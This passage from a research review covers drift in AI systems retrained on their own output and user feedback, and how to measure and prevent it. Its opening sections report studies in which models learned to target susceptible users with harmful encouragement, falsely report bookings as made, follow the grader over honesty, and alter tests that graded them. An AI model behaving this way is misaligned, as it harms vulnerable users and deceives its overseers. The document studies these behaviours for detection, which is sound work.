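Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with only some users rewarding encouragement, since it is unrealistic to assume that everyone with a drug problem would. The system received a short description of each user, and the descriptions of the susceptible ones implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the system learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving the rest appropriate advice. The result did not depend on describing the susceptible users as gullible, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

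Shapira and colleagues' formula helps explain why the other 98% did not prevent this. It sets answer probabilities separately for each message x, which includes the user's description. If the model can tell the groups apart, good ratings from one group do not stop it from learning something different for the other. Hillel and colleagues likewise found that the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the data.

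Such behaviour is easy to miss. If a system harms 2% of its users and behaves well with everyone else, a random sample of 100 conversations with different users has a 13% chance of containing no harmful case. Williams and colleagues found that the system trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

#### Safeguards that changed the behaviour

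Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard was working.

They also had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking experiment, it stopped the system from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the system learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter had removed the most obvious way to avoid a bad rating, but the system was still rewarded for avoiding one. The same could have happened at Cursor if the company had penalised broken tool calls but left some other way to escape a penalty.

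When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The training had not included such reasoning. They suggest that training on the answers had also changed how the model explains them, so developers cannot rely on its written reasoning to expose the problem.

#### How far the results apply

All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected harmful behaviour to earn good ratings. They acknowledge that the setting with undecided users was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to target susceptible users if their feedback rewards harmful behaviour, but it does not measure how often real users give such feedback. Harmful behaviour also rose in versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited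 to one small model.

The GPT-4o update is real-world evidence of general sycophancy, but not of a model targeting vulnerable users. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these cases do not show that the model had learned to treat such users differently.

### Models that side with the grader

The systems that Williams and colleagues trained responded to signs of what a particular user would reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether training also makes a model respond more generally to what it believes its grader rewards, a tendency they call reward-seeking. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that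 follows its developers' wishes whenever the grader and the developers agree.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader and another authority wanted opposite things. They trained one copy of a model on documents with one assignment of preferences, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference in behaviour between the copies measures how strongly the model follows the grader.

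The description had to set the grader's preference against users' preferences to show which one the model was following. If the model had learned only that the grader likes a certain coding style, it might have concluded that users like it too and adopted the style to help them.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a single training run, which did not include safety training. Some documents concerned trivial matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions followed the grader more strongly than the early ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, how much the model favored one over the other changed much less between versions. The later versions had therefore not simply become more responsive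 to anything in the documents.

The researchers then tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise after reading that the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted opposite things.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
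| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early version when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A general decline in honesty would not explain this, because the late version would then have broken more promises in both columns. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

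Training that encourages reward hacking also made models adapt their coding style more to the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to alter the tests that graded them. On short tasks, the average effect of the grader's preference on coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that trick.

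The o3 results come from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and the increase was clearer on some coding tasks than on others. Automated graders scored the model during that training, so the study does not show that learning from live users has the same effect. In a retraining loop, the system that turns users' reactions into rewards would act as the grader. A model that followed this grader too closely would exploit any difference between its scores and what users need. Cursor's discarded tool calls show that such differences can arise by accident.

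*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that reinforcement learning on more diverse tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. Attending to what earns a reward can work in every task, while a trick such as breaking a tool call works only in some. This is still a hypothesis about real systems, but if it is right, adding more kinds of tasks does not necessarily protect against reward hacking.

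*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports four controlled experiments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as overstating their confidence in their answers or copying text to raise an automatic score. Sometimes the models' ordinary performance scores stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove once learned.

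## Measuring drift while scores are rising

A shortcut can spread while a system's ordinary scores hold steady or improve, so a developer has to measure the language separately. Some measurements need no users, so the developer can repeat them after every round. Others, such as labelling errors by hand or running an experiment with live users, take longer and suit versions close to release.

### Run every version on the same inputs

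During the school holidays, the museum's app may mention dinosaurs twice as often because more children ask for them. To rule out changes in traffic as the cause, the engineers can store 1,000 requests with their routes and have every version answer all of them at the same sampling temperature. If one version mentions the marble horse in 300 answers and the next in 200, the difference can't come from the requests.

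Small differences may still be due to chance, because a model that samples its words answers the same request differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures this variation with a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice. Kaplan looks for changes in traits such as self-interest, but the method works for any property a developer can score. On self-interest, two runs of an unchanged model typically differed by about three percentage points, so a shift of that size between versions would be little evidence of drift.

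Kaplan wrote 30 questions for this trait and had a model paraphrase each one six ways. Answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to be similar, so the analysis treats the 30 questions as independent evidence, not the 180 paraphrases. For the same reason, the museum's engineers should not count 50 requests for the map room as 50 separate tests.

All the test conditions have to stay the same too. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) gave chatbots the same items every day. Answers differed more between days than between two runs on the same day, most likely because the order of the items changed daily.

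Whether the model reasoned before answering made a much larger difference in Kaplan's study. After training on medical advice, three-quarters of which was harmful, Qwen3.5-9B gave the desired answer on self-interest less often than a version trained on correct advice. The gap was only 1.2 points with reasoning switched on, but 30.4 points with it switched off. A developer who offers both modes therefore has to test both.

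Stored prompts gradually become less like users' current requests. Meta periodically updated the prompts it used to compare versions of its AI characters, and kept them separate from the training data. New prompts make the test more realistic, but the developer has to run older versions of the model on them too in order to compare results across versions.

### Compare vocabulary at equal length

The number of distinct words in a text tends to rise with its length. A common alternative, the type-token ratio, divides that number by the total number of words, but it tends to fall as the text gets longer.

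Suppose the app chooses each word at random from 100 equally likely words. The old version writes 300 words in response to the test requests, and the new one writes 150. On average, the results are as follows.

| | Old version, all 300 words | New version, all 150 words | Old version, 150 of its words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 95 | 78 | 78 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

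The new version chooses its words exactly as the old one did but writes less, which becomes clear when the engineers compare 150 words from each. Without that comparison, the vocabulary seems to have shrunk by 17 words, yet the language seems much more varied when judged by the ratio.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) equalises length by cutting every news summary to the length of the shortest. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) instead joins all the texts from one source and calculates the ratio for each segment of 1,000 words. Cutting texts keeps only their beginnings, which may be unusually formulaic. In the stories that models wrote for *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025), much of the repetition between stories was in the openings. The museum would do better to draw whole directions at random until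 each version's sample reaches the same number of words, then repeat the draw and average the results.

Deshpande and colleagues also applied an existing method that picks varied stories for training without accounting for length. The stories it picked were on average 50 words shorter than the ones it rejected, so a model trained on them could learn to write shorter stories rather than more varied ones.

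Even when samples are the same length, a count of distinct words is slow to show drift. If "gallery" rises from 60% to 90% of the combined uses of "gallery" and "hall", both words still appear, so the count stays at two. Entropy, which measures how evenly the uses are spread, falls from 0.97 to 0.47 bits, making the change visible long before "hall" disappears.

### Look for repeated phrases and repeated answers

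Repetition often shows up in phrases first. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares collections of eight million words by people and by language models. The frequency curves look very similar for single words but diverge for longer sequences, which the models repeat more. This agrees with Riis's finding that phrases disappear faster than words when a model learns from its own text.

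A developer can count every sequence of up to four words in the old and new versions' answers, then list the sequences whose frequency increased most. The list would include new verbal habits that nobody had thought to look for, whereas OpenAI's first check for "goblin" depended on a researcher having noticed the word.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends three measures that overlap little with one another:

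- The compression ratio is a text's original size divided by its size after file compression. Repetitive text compresses more, so a higher ratio means less variety.
- Self-repetition counts how often four-word sequences from one output turn up in others.
- Self-BLEU measures how closely each output matches the others, using a score designed for comparing translations.

The paper warns that none of these scores is meaningfully comparable between texts of different lengths.

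It also matters whether the developer measures variety within an answer or between answers. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared essays by 240 people with essays by four versions of ChatGPT, each of which wrote the same exam essay 30 times. The six measures included how evenly each writer used different words and how soon words recurred. Essays by the two newest versions, o4-mini and 4.5, were less repetitive than those by the older versions, but they were also the least like people's. A model's writing can therefore become less like human writing as its diversity rises.

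Kendro and colleagues scored each essay separately, so their results do not show whether the 30 essays resembled one another. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) pooled models' answers to a word-listing task and found them much less varied than people's. The most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was substantially more varied than newer models from the same company. To detect this kind of narrowing, the museum's engineers would have each version answer every stored request ten times and compare the answers.

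Distance from human text also needs more than one measure. Nearly all the studies surveyed in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) found less varied vocabulary in AI text than in human text, but two found the opposite. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), models used a narrower range of grammatical constructions than journalists but, with one exception, a wider range of words.

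A simple way to measure the distance between two texts is to add up the absolute differences in each word's share and halve the total. If people choose "gallery" 60% of the time and the app chooses it 90%, the distance for this pair of words is 30 percentage points. People should write about the same routes as the app, since otherwise the distance will partly reflect differences in subject. The distance between two random halves of the human text shows how much to expect from chance.

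### Count what a description fits

Varied directions can still lead a visitor to the wrong door. A developer can measure how specific a description is by counting the things that fit it. "Small red chair" is more specific than "red chair" because it fits fewer objects. In the museum, "Go past the marble horse and take the second door on the left" may fit one door, while "Go down the corridor and turn left" fits six. With this count, the developer can detect vague directions even when the visitor found the room.

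Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, applied the idea to 5,000 photographs. They used a model to score how well each description matched its own photograph and the 4,999 others, and measured specificity by the rank of the correct photograph. A rank of 1 means that no other photograph fitted better.

| Description | Average rank of the right photograph |
|---|---|
| One person's caption | 26.8 |
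| The same caption in more words, with no new information | 34.2 |
| Details from five people's captions combined | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini's own description | 7.9 |

The wordier caption was slightly less specific. In another test, asking GPT-4o-mini to be concise made its descriptions shorter and a little more specific, while a 200-character limit made them less specific. A developer therefore cannot measure specificity by length.

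The order of the four kinds of description stayed the same when Kapur and colleagues compared each photograph with only three others, so the test can be useful with few comparisons. However, CLIP, the scoring model they used, is poor at spatial relationships, which makes it a bad choice for judging directions such as "the second door on the left". A program that reads the floor plan would be more reliable.

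People can do the counting when no program can. In *The division of labor in communication* (2018), 20 people rated how well each of 122 labels fitted the intended object and a similar one nearby. The study gives the example of "Pyrex glass", which may be more specific than the longer "large measuring glass".

The most direct test is to measure whether new users can find the target and how many wrong turns they take. A listener model is cheaper and can test every version, but the developer must keep it unchanged, or improvements in the listener will look like better descriptions.

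Listener models also make mistakes. Wright and Suhr's gaze-predicting listener ended on the right object for 84.4% of a set of human descriptions, all of which people had understood. *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a listener that rated most descriptions as either very good or very bad because its training rewarded confident answers. Such a listener may miss a gradual loss of detail.

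If a listener can ask questions, the number it asks could measure the effort it needs to identify a target. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) reduced each description to its least informative attribute, and every model tested responded by asking questions. If the listener needs more questions to identify the same targets, the descriptions have probably lost useful detail.

### Break the results down

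An average can rise while performance on hard tasks falls. Suppose 80% of the museum's stored requests are for easy routes and 20% for hard ones. If success rises from 80% to 90% on easy routes and falls from 60% to 40% on hard ones, the overall rate still rises from 76% to 80%.

The same can happen with different kinds of behaviour. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, Kaplan found clear shifts in two, while the overall score did not change.

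Breaking results down by user group can expose faults that affect few people. Nie and colleagues found that Meta's characters sometimes answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. On a set of hard cases, this happened 75% of the time before the team corrected the training data and 1.5% of the time afterwards. An average over all languages could easily have hidden the problem.

The stored requests should include enough from each user group to measure that group separately. The number of stored requests from a group stays the same even if its members stop using the app and its share of live traffic shrinks. But testing more groups produces more false alarms. If the engineers test 20 groups separately at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. They should choose the main groups in advance and repeat the test before acting on a surprising result.

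### Label errors by hand

To find some faults, such as a missing landmark, someone must compare the output with what it was meant to convey. Reviewers should see the map and the planned route without being told which version wrote the directions. They should also check outputs that led to success, which Kojima and colleagues did not examine.

The developer should report each type of error as a share of all outputs rather than as a share of failures. Labellers can still sample failures and successes separately, as long as the developer weights each sample by its true share of all outputs.

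Rare errors require large samples. In the card game, visible underspecification rose from an estimated 5.5% to 7.0% of all instructions. To detect such a rise, a developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

labelled outputs from each version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With these rates,

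n = 7.84 · (0.0520 + 0.0651) / 0.015² ≈ 4,100.

At a minute each, labelling 4,100 outputs from both versions would take about 137 hours. Larger changes need far fewer labels.

| Rate in the old version | Rate in the new version | Labelled outputs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 7.0% | 4,100 |
| 5.5% | 8.5% | 1,130 |
| 5.5% | 11.0% | 390 |

Kojima and colleagues collected about 1,930 instructions per round. Even if they had labelled every instruction in the first and last rounds, they could have reliably detected only rises of about 2.2 percentage points or more. A developer with a small service may need to combine several rounds or generate extra outputs from stored inputs to detect smaller rises.

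The formula assumes that the outputs are independent. If both versions answer the same requests and tend to fail on the same ones, comparing them request by request requires fewer labels. If many of the outputs come from a few users or routes, the developer needs more labels.

### Check the model that does the labelling

Developers often use a language model to label outputs instead of people. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a study of diversity, found that its model judge matched people's labels 80.9% of the time in a check of 100 outputs. Even a much more accurate judge can make a rare fault hard to measure.

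Suppose a judge catches 80% of underspecified outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so it is right about 94% of the time. When the true rate of underspecified outputs rises from 5.5% to 7.0%, the share the judge flags rises from 9.1% to 10.3%. This measured rise is smaller than the true one, and detecting it takes about 10,800 outputs per version, compared with 4,100 for a judge that makes no errors.

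Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a comparison if they are the same for both versions. This is a good reason to trust differences more than absolute rates, but the biases may change when the writing does. If the new version's shorter sentences lead the judge to wrongly flag only 3% of good outputs, the reported rate falls from 9.1% to 8.4% while the true rate rises. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's labels for every version, not only when the developer first chooses the judge.

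The comparison also fails if the judge changes. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had language models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using the same instructions throughout. The share of papers rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two Gemini models. Running the same version twice changed the verdict on at most five of about two dozen papers. A developer who updated the judge between rounds could mistake such a change for a large drop in the system's quality.

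The two Claude versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on one set of 57 papers, so rankings may hold up better than pass rates when the judge changes. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not make their verdicts agree, and the two Claude versions were still 79 points apart.

A judge model may change even if its name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a strong effect with GPT-4o as the judge in May 2026 and none in June, although the researchers used the same dated version both times. They conclude that the model must have changed without notice. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this risk because the developer can keep a copy. If the developer has to switch judges, the old and new judges should both score the same stored outputs to measure the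 difference between them.

LLM judges are also a poor substitute for counting words. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found that a judge's scores for five models broadly followed human ratings but differed in magnitude, and with so few models none of the correlations was significant. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) warns that nobody can reliably correct a judge's diversity scores for length afterwards. People also have trouble rating diversity because they tend to confuse it with quality. It makes sense to measure vocabulary and repetition with a program and to use people or LLM judges for faults that a program can't count.

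### Follow style through each stage of training

Comparing finished versions shows that a habit has spread, but not where it came from. Meta's team looks for the source by tracking what Nie and colleagues call artifact features. Each is a small program that takes a reply and returns a yes or no, such as whether it contains "I feel like…", or a number, such as how many emojis it has.

The team first compares how common each feature is in the replies annotators preferred and in those they rejected, then does the same for the replies the reward model selected as training examples and those it rejected. Finally, they measure the features in the chat model's replies after each of three training stages: imitating sample answers, learning from pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning.

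Suppose "I feel like" appears in 10% of preferred replies and 6% of rejected ones. Suppose also that it appears in 7% of the model's replies after the first two stages of training and in 14% after reinforcement learning. Most of the increase came during reinforcement learning, and the reward may have encouraged it. However, annotators may have preferred those replies for their warmth rather than for the phrase. The team could test whether the phrase itself raises the reward by deleting it from some replies and having the reward model score them again.

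Both kinds of comparison are necessary, because a developer who compared only preferred and rejected replies could have missed the emojis that Meta's model picked up from its prompts.

### Keep a frozen version in use

None of these tests shows whether live users are succeeding because the system has improved or because the users themselves have. To find out, a developer can keep an earlier version unchanged and randomly assign some users to it, as Kojima and colleagues did in their final round with their first model.

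Suppose the museum's frozen reference version got 80% of visitors to the right room when it was new. A year later it gets 84% there, and the latest version gets 88%. Half of the eight-point rise is therefore due to changes in the visitors, their requests or the building, and half to the newer version. This calculation is less reliable if visitors have learned habits that help only with the newer version.

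Companies more often compare a new version with the one it would replace. Meta's A/B tests usually gave each version 10% of traffic for a week. Such a test can catch a sudden failure but may miss a slow decline. If each version includes 2% fewer landmarks than the last, every comparison shows only a small drop, but after 14 updates about a quarter of the landmarks are gone.

Meta's emoji counts show how much the choice of baseline matters. In Nie and colleagues' chart, the share of replies with emojis rose 238.5% between version 1 and version 15, to more than three times its starting level. They describe the fall in emojis after version 12 as a sign that their process corrects itself. Users may have liked the overall increase, but a comparison with version 12 alone would not have shown it.

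The results should include everyone the developer assigned to a version, even those who stopped using it. Meta's measure of engagement depth averages only over people who used the characters at least once during the test. Suppose 50 light users send two messages each and 50 heavy users send ten, for an average of six. If 20 of the light users give up on a new version before sending anything, the average among the rest rises to seven, although nobody has written more. Meta also reports engagement breadth, which would fall in this case because it includes people who don't return.

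Users kept on a frozen version get an inferior product, so the group should be small, and the developer must still fix safety faults in the old version. The experiment also has the weaknesses of the metrics it uses. OpenAI's A/B test favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o because users liked it, and a frozen reference would not have changed that result. The developer should therefore apply the specificity tests and hand labelling to both groups' outputs, as well as comparing ratings and use.

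### Telling drift from harmless change

Most symptoms of drift also have an innocent explanation, and a particular check can usually separate the two.

| Symptom | Likely cause if it is drift | Check that separates it from harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct words | Word-choice reinforcement | Compare equal numbers of words on the same inputs. If the gap disappears, the system is only writing less. |
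| One word displaces another with the same meaning | A low sampling temperature and training on the system's own output | Compare the words' shares with those in human text about the same inputs. |
| A phrase spreads to unrelated requests | A reward for style, or old outputs in the prompts and sample answers | Compare preferred with rejected outputs, then measure the phrase after each training stage. |
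| Outputs get shorter while success holds steady | A success label that ignores users' effort | Count the targets that fit each output, and record new users' time and wrong turns. If neither gets worse, the missing words were unnecessary. |
| Underspecification makes up more of the failures | Loss of descriptive detail | Label a sample of all outputs. If the overall rate is steady, other errors have simply become rarer. |
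| Satisfaction rises | Dissatisfied users have left, or the system flatters those who remain | Include everyone assigned to each version, break results down by group, and check answers for accuracy. |
| Task success rises but the stored tests show no improvement | Users have adapted to the system's faults | Randomly assign new users to the latest version or the frozen one. |
| A judge's scores change suddenly | A real change in the system's outputs | Have the current judge score stored outputs again. If their scores have changed too, the judge is at least partly responsible. |

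## Preventing drift and repairing a drifted system

Developers can counter drift when they select training data, choose a training method or release a system. Many remedies have been tried only with simulated partners, and those in commercial use are usually combined, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Keep people's words in the training data

The most direct remedy for word-choice reinforcement is to include a fixed share of human-written text in every retraining round. In the museum's two-word example, where people choose "gallery" 60% of the time, how often the system chooses it in the long run depends on that share and on the sampling temperature.

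| Human-written share | Sampling temperature | "Gallery" in the output, long run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 99% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 90% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 74% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 69% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 69% |

When half the text is human-written, raising the temperature to 0.75 helps as much as keeping it at 0.5 and replacing all the model's text with human text. However, visitors see more odd sentences at the higher temperature. The museum could use that temperature for a small group of visitors and train only on their records.

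Paying people to write new directions every round is expensive, but users already write to the system for free. Gul and Artzi used this kind of text in CoGen, their game with ten abstract pictures. Whenever the model matched a description to the right picture, that description became a training example for writing its own. The museum's app could likewise train on the phrase "the room with the old globes" when a visitor asks for that room and the app finds the right one.

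CoGen also favours the candidate descriptions from which it would be most likely to pick the right picture as a listener. Over four rounds, its human partners' accuracy rose by 26 percentage points, and the model's accuracy as a listener rose from 53.3% to 72.8%. By the second round, CoGen was ahead of the baseline's final results, with less than a third as many interactions. When the researchers brought back the first model in the last round, it did at most 2.6 percentage points better than before, so the players' practice explains little of the gain.

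The full system's descriptions also moved closer to human ones, while the baseline's drifted away. Gul and Artzi measured this with MAUVE, which automatically scores how similar two collections of text are. Reusing human sentences had the largest effect on this similarity.

Gul and Artzi also measured how much the descriptions of one picture varied when the other nine pictures changed. Some variation is desirable because a good speaker mentions whatever sets the target apart from the other pictures. This variation collapsed in the baseline, but the versions that checked their candidates kept much more of it. This suggests that checking protects useful detail, although they call the analysis rudimentary.

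Checking requires the model to write and score several outputs for every one it uses. The model can also pick up prejudices or deliberate abuse from users' sentences, so Gul and Artzi recommend adding safeguards before using the method in a public service. The players in their own study were a fixed group of paid workers.

### Balance and clean the records

If most visitors ask for the café, directions to it will dominate the museum's records, and the model will get little training on harder routes. Meta limits this kind of imbalance when it selects conversations for its AI characters. Nie and colleagues describe a program that removes near-duplicate prompts and then applies quotas. At least 10% of the sample must be first turns of conversations, and no character may supply more than 3%.

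Mixing in older examples helps a model keep its earlier skills. Meta includes the data originally used to train Llama 3.1 in the first two stages of its own training. Version 7 still scored lower than the Llama baseline, with 79.5% against 83.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 50.5% against 68.0% on a set of difficult maths problems. Nie and colleagues don't report a version trained without the old data, so it is unknown how much loss that data prevented.

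Meta's phrase filter, which cut repetitive phrases by 60%, targets a habit that has already appeared. Meta also tries to keep habits from reaching the reward model by filtering out pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model can't learn to judge replies by those features. The team combined several fixes, including a penalty for long replies during reinforcement learning, to reduce replies that repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. These replies became 57.8% less common in live traffic.

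When a reaction is unclear, the developer can leave the record out. Meta applies a similar rule to its sample answers, adding the best of several replies to the training set only if its reward is above a fixed threshold. Leaving records out makes the dataset smaller, and Kongsilp's simulated shops declined when they had few lessons, even when most of those lessons were correct. It can also unbalance the data. If visitors who are still learning English seldom react clearly, the museum will discard more of their records, so it should check how much of each group's data it keeps.

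### Restart from the original model or continue from the latest

Restarting from the original model removes anything the latest model has learned that is no longer in the data, but it can't remove a habit that the data still contains. Gul and Artzi restarted this way in every round, and their system's vocabulary still shrank. Meta begins its training from Llama 3.1, yet its characters came to overuse "OMG".

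Each restart also takes longer than the last if the developer keeps all the old records. In Kojima and colleagues' card game, continuing from the previous model was faster than restarting and worked as well over seven rounds. Restarting therefore makes most sense as a repair, after the developer has found a fault and removed it from the data.

### Penalise distance from a reference model

During reinforcement learning, a developer can make the model pay for moving away from a reference model. Training then maximises

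average of r(x, y) − κ · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for answer y to message x, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference. The number κ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

summed over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability.

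In the ideal case, the result is Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy with an optimisation pressure of 1/κ. A small κ therefore means heavy pressure, which lets training exploit faults in the reward, as when the museum's app came to agree with most mistaken visitors. With a very large κ, the model can hardly change, so it keeps the reference model's faults.

The KL penalty also protects rare words poorly, because it weights each answer by the new model's probability of giving it. Suppose the reference model uses "archway" 1% of the time. If the new model never uses it and otherwise keeps the same proportions, the divergence is only 0.01. If the new model uses it 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.14. The penalty is therefore much larger for overusing a rare word than for dropping it.

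A developer who always uses the latest model as the reference may allow a slow drift that a fixed reference would resist. If "gallery" rises from 60% to 90% in one step, the divergence is 0.23. If it rises in six steps of five points, and each new model becomes the reference for the next, the six divergences add up to only 0.04.

Meta's method lies between these two. Nie and colleagues use a KL penalty whose reference is a moving average of the initial model and later versions from the same training run, so the reference follows the model with a delay. Reinforcement learning starts after the model has been trained to imitate sample answers, so the reference may already produce any stock phrases in those answers. They don't compare penalty strengths, so their results can't show how strong the penalty should be.

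### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried to separate progress on a task from the odd language that often comes with it. Their method alternates between training on the task and a short period of imitation:

1. Start with a model trained on human text, called the student, and copy it to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task for a limited number of steps.
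3. Have the teacher produce outputs for many inputs, always choosing the most likely word.
4. Train the student to imitate those outputs, again for a limited number of steps.
5. Let the student's partner adjust to its new language, then copy the student to make the next teacher.

A student with little time to learn should pick up the regular patterns in the teacher's language before its oddities. The teacher needs to train long enough to make progress it can pass on, but not so long that its language drifts before the student imitates it.

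The researchers tested this in a translation game between two programs. The sender translated a French caption into English, and the receiver translated the English into German. Both had learned from human translations, but the game scored only the quality of the German. The sender's English could therefore depart from normal English as long as the receiver could still translate it.

The table shows changes in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The German score began at 15.7 and the English score at 29.4.

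| Training method | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Task only, with the sender frozen | +5.3 | No change |
| Task plus human translations, weight 0.1 | +11.8 | Fell |
| Task plus human translations, weight 1 | +11.7 | Stopped drifting |
| Task plus human translations, weight 5 | +9.0 | Stopped drifting |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | Preserved |

Replaying human translations during task training involved a trade-off, because a low weight didn't protect the English and a high one held back the German. Seeded iterated learning did well on both, but when the researchers stopped it and went back to ordinary task training, the English deteriorated sharply while the German kept improving.

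The method may narrow vocabulary in a retraining loop because the student learns from the teacher's most likely words. This kind of training narrows vocabulary fastest when a model learns only from its own output. Lu and colleagues report that the language kept its general statistics, but the sender still had trouble with rare words.

#### Adding human text to the teacher's training

A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found faults in both main methods. Replaying human translations worked at first, but after about 150,000 training steps the model's English suddenly collapsed. Giving the replayed translations more weight only delayed the collapse. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but the model became worse at predicting how people would translate a caption.

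The supervised variant combines the two by replaying human translations while the teacher trains on the task, and the student still learns only from the teacher. It ended with the highest English score and a German score similar to the others', and it didn't collapse late in training. It also predicted human translations better than the original method did, though not as well as simple replay.

The collapse may have come from a mismatch in subject matter, since the human translations were of talks and the task used captions. Lu and colleagues found that the collapse coincided with the point where the two kinds of training began to push the model in opposite directions, though they don't claim to know the exact mechanism. The result is a reason for the museum to collect human directions for its own routes instead of borrowing text from guidebooks.

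They also tried mixing human translations with the teacher's outputs in the student's training data, which is closer to the fixed human-written share in the museum example. Even the best mixture did worse than the supervised variant, and the results depended heavily on the proportions, so a fixed share can need careful tuning.

### Train several tasks together

Drift can also change a word's meaning while leaving its form intact. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studies pairs of programs in which an instructor gives commands and an executor carries them out. If both learn only from success, "push red" can come to mean "push blue" without any loss of reward.

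They prove how this happens in a very simple game. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and says "push red" or "push blue". The correct button is red for a triangle and blue for a square. Let θ_I be the chance that the instructor gives the correct command, and θ_E the chance that the executor obeys its ordinary meaning. If θ_I + θ_E starts below 1, training reverses the meanings. For example, if the instructor is initially correct 30% of the time and the executor obeys 60% of the time, the executor learns to do the opposite of what the command ordinarily means.

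Suppose a second instructor plays a game with the buttons swapped, and both instructors share the same executor. If the two instructors start out identical, their errors push the executor in opposite directions and cancel out. Each instructor then adapts to the executor's existing understanding, which strengthens that understanding. Jacob and colleagues prove that the meanings can't reverse in this case, as long as the executor starts out obeying more than half the time.

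They then tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which the instructor chooses among 500 common human-written commands, such as "attack with dragon". A single-task executor trained only on the original rules, while a multitask executor trained on three sets of rules with a separate instructor for each. To test for drift, the researchers paired each executor with an instructor that had learned only from human examples. With this instructor, the single-task executor won 48.4% of games and the multitask executor won 60.7%.

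Part of this advantage came from extra training, because the multitask executor played as many games under each set of rules as the single-task executor did under one. When the single-task executor was trained for three times as long, the pair won 59.2% of games. In tests with three other instructors, the multitask executor still led the longer-trained single-task executor by 2.4 to 4.2 percentage points. But on the original rules with its own instructor, the single-task pair won 86.9% of games after the longer training, compared with 76.5% for the multitask pair. With equal total training, multitask training reduced drift slightly but made performance on that game considerably worse.

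Human users don't retrain along with the system, so they are less likely to accept a reversed meaning. Training on varied tasks could still help the museum. If one model gives directions and also answers questions about the exhibits, more of its training favors the ordinary sense of "marble horse". But shared training can also spread faults, as OpenAI found when a habit rewarded in one personality turned up in the others.

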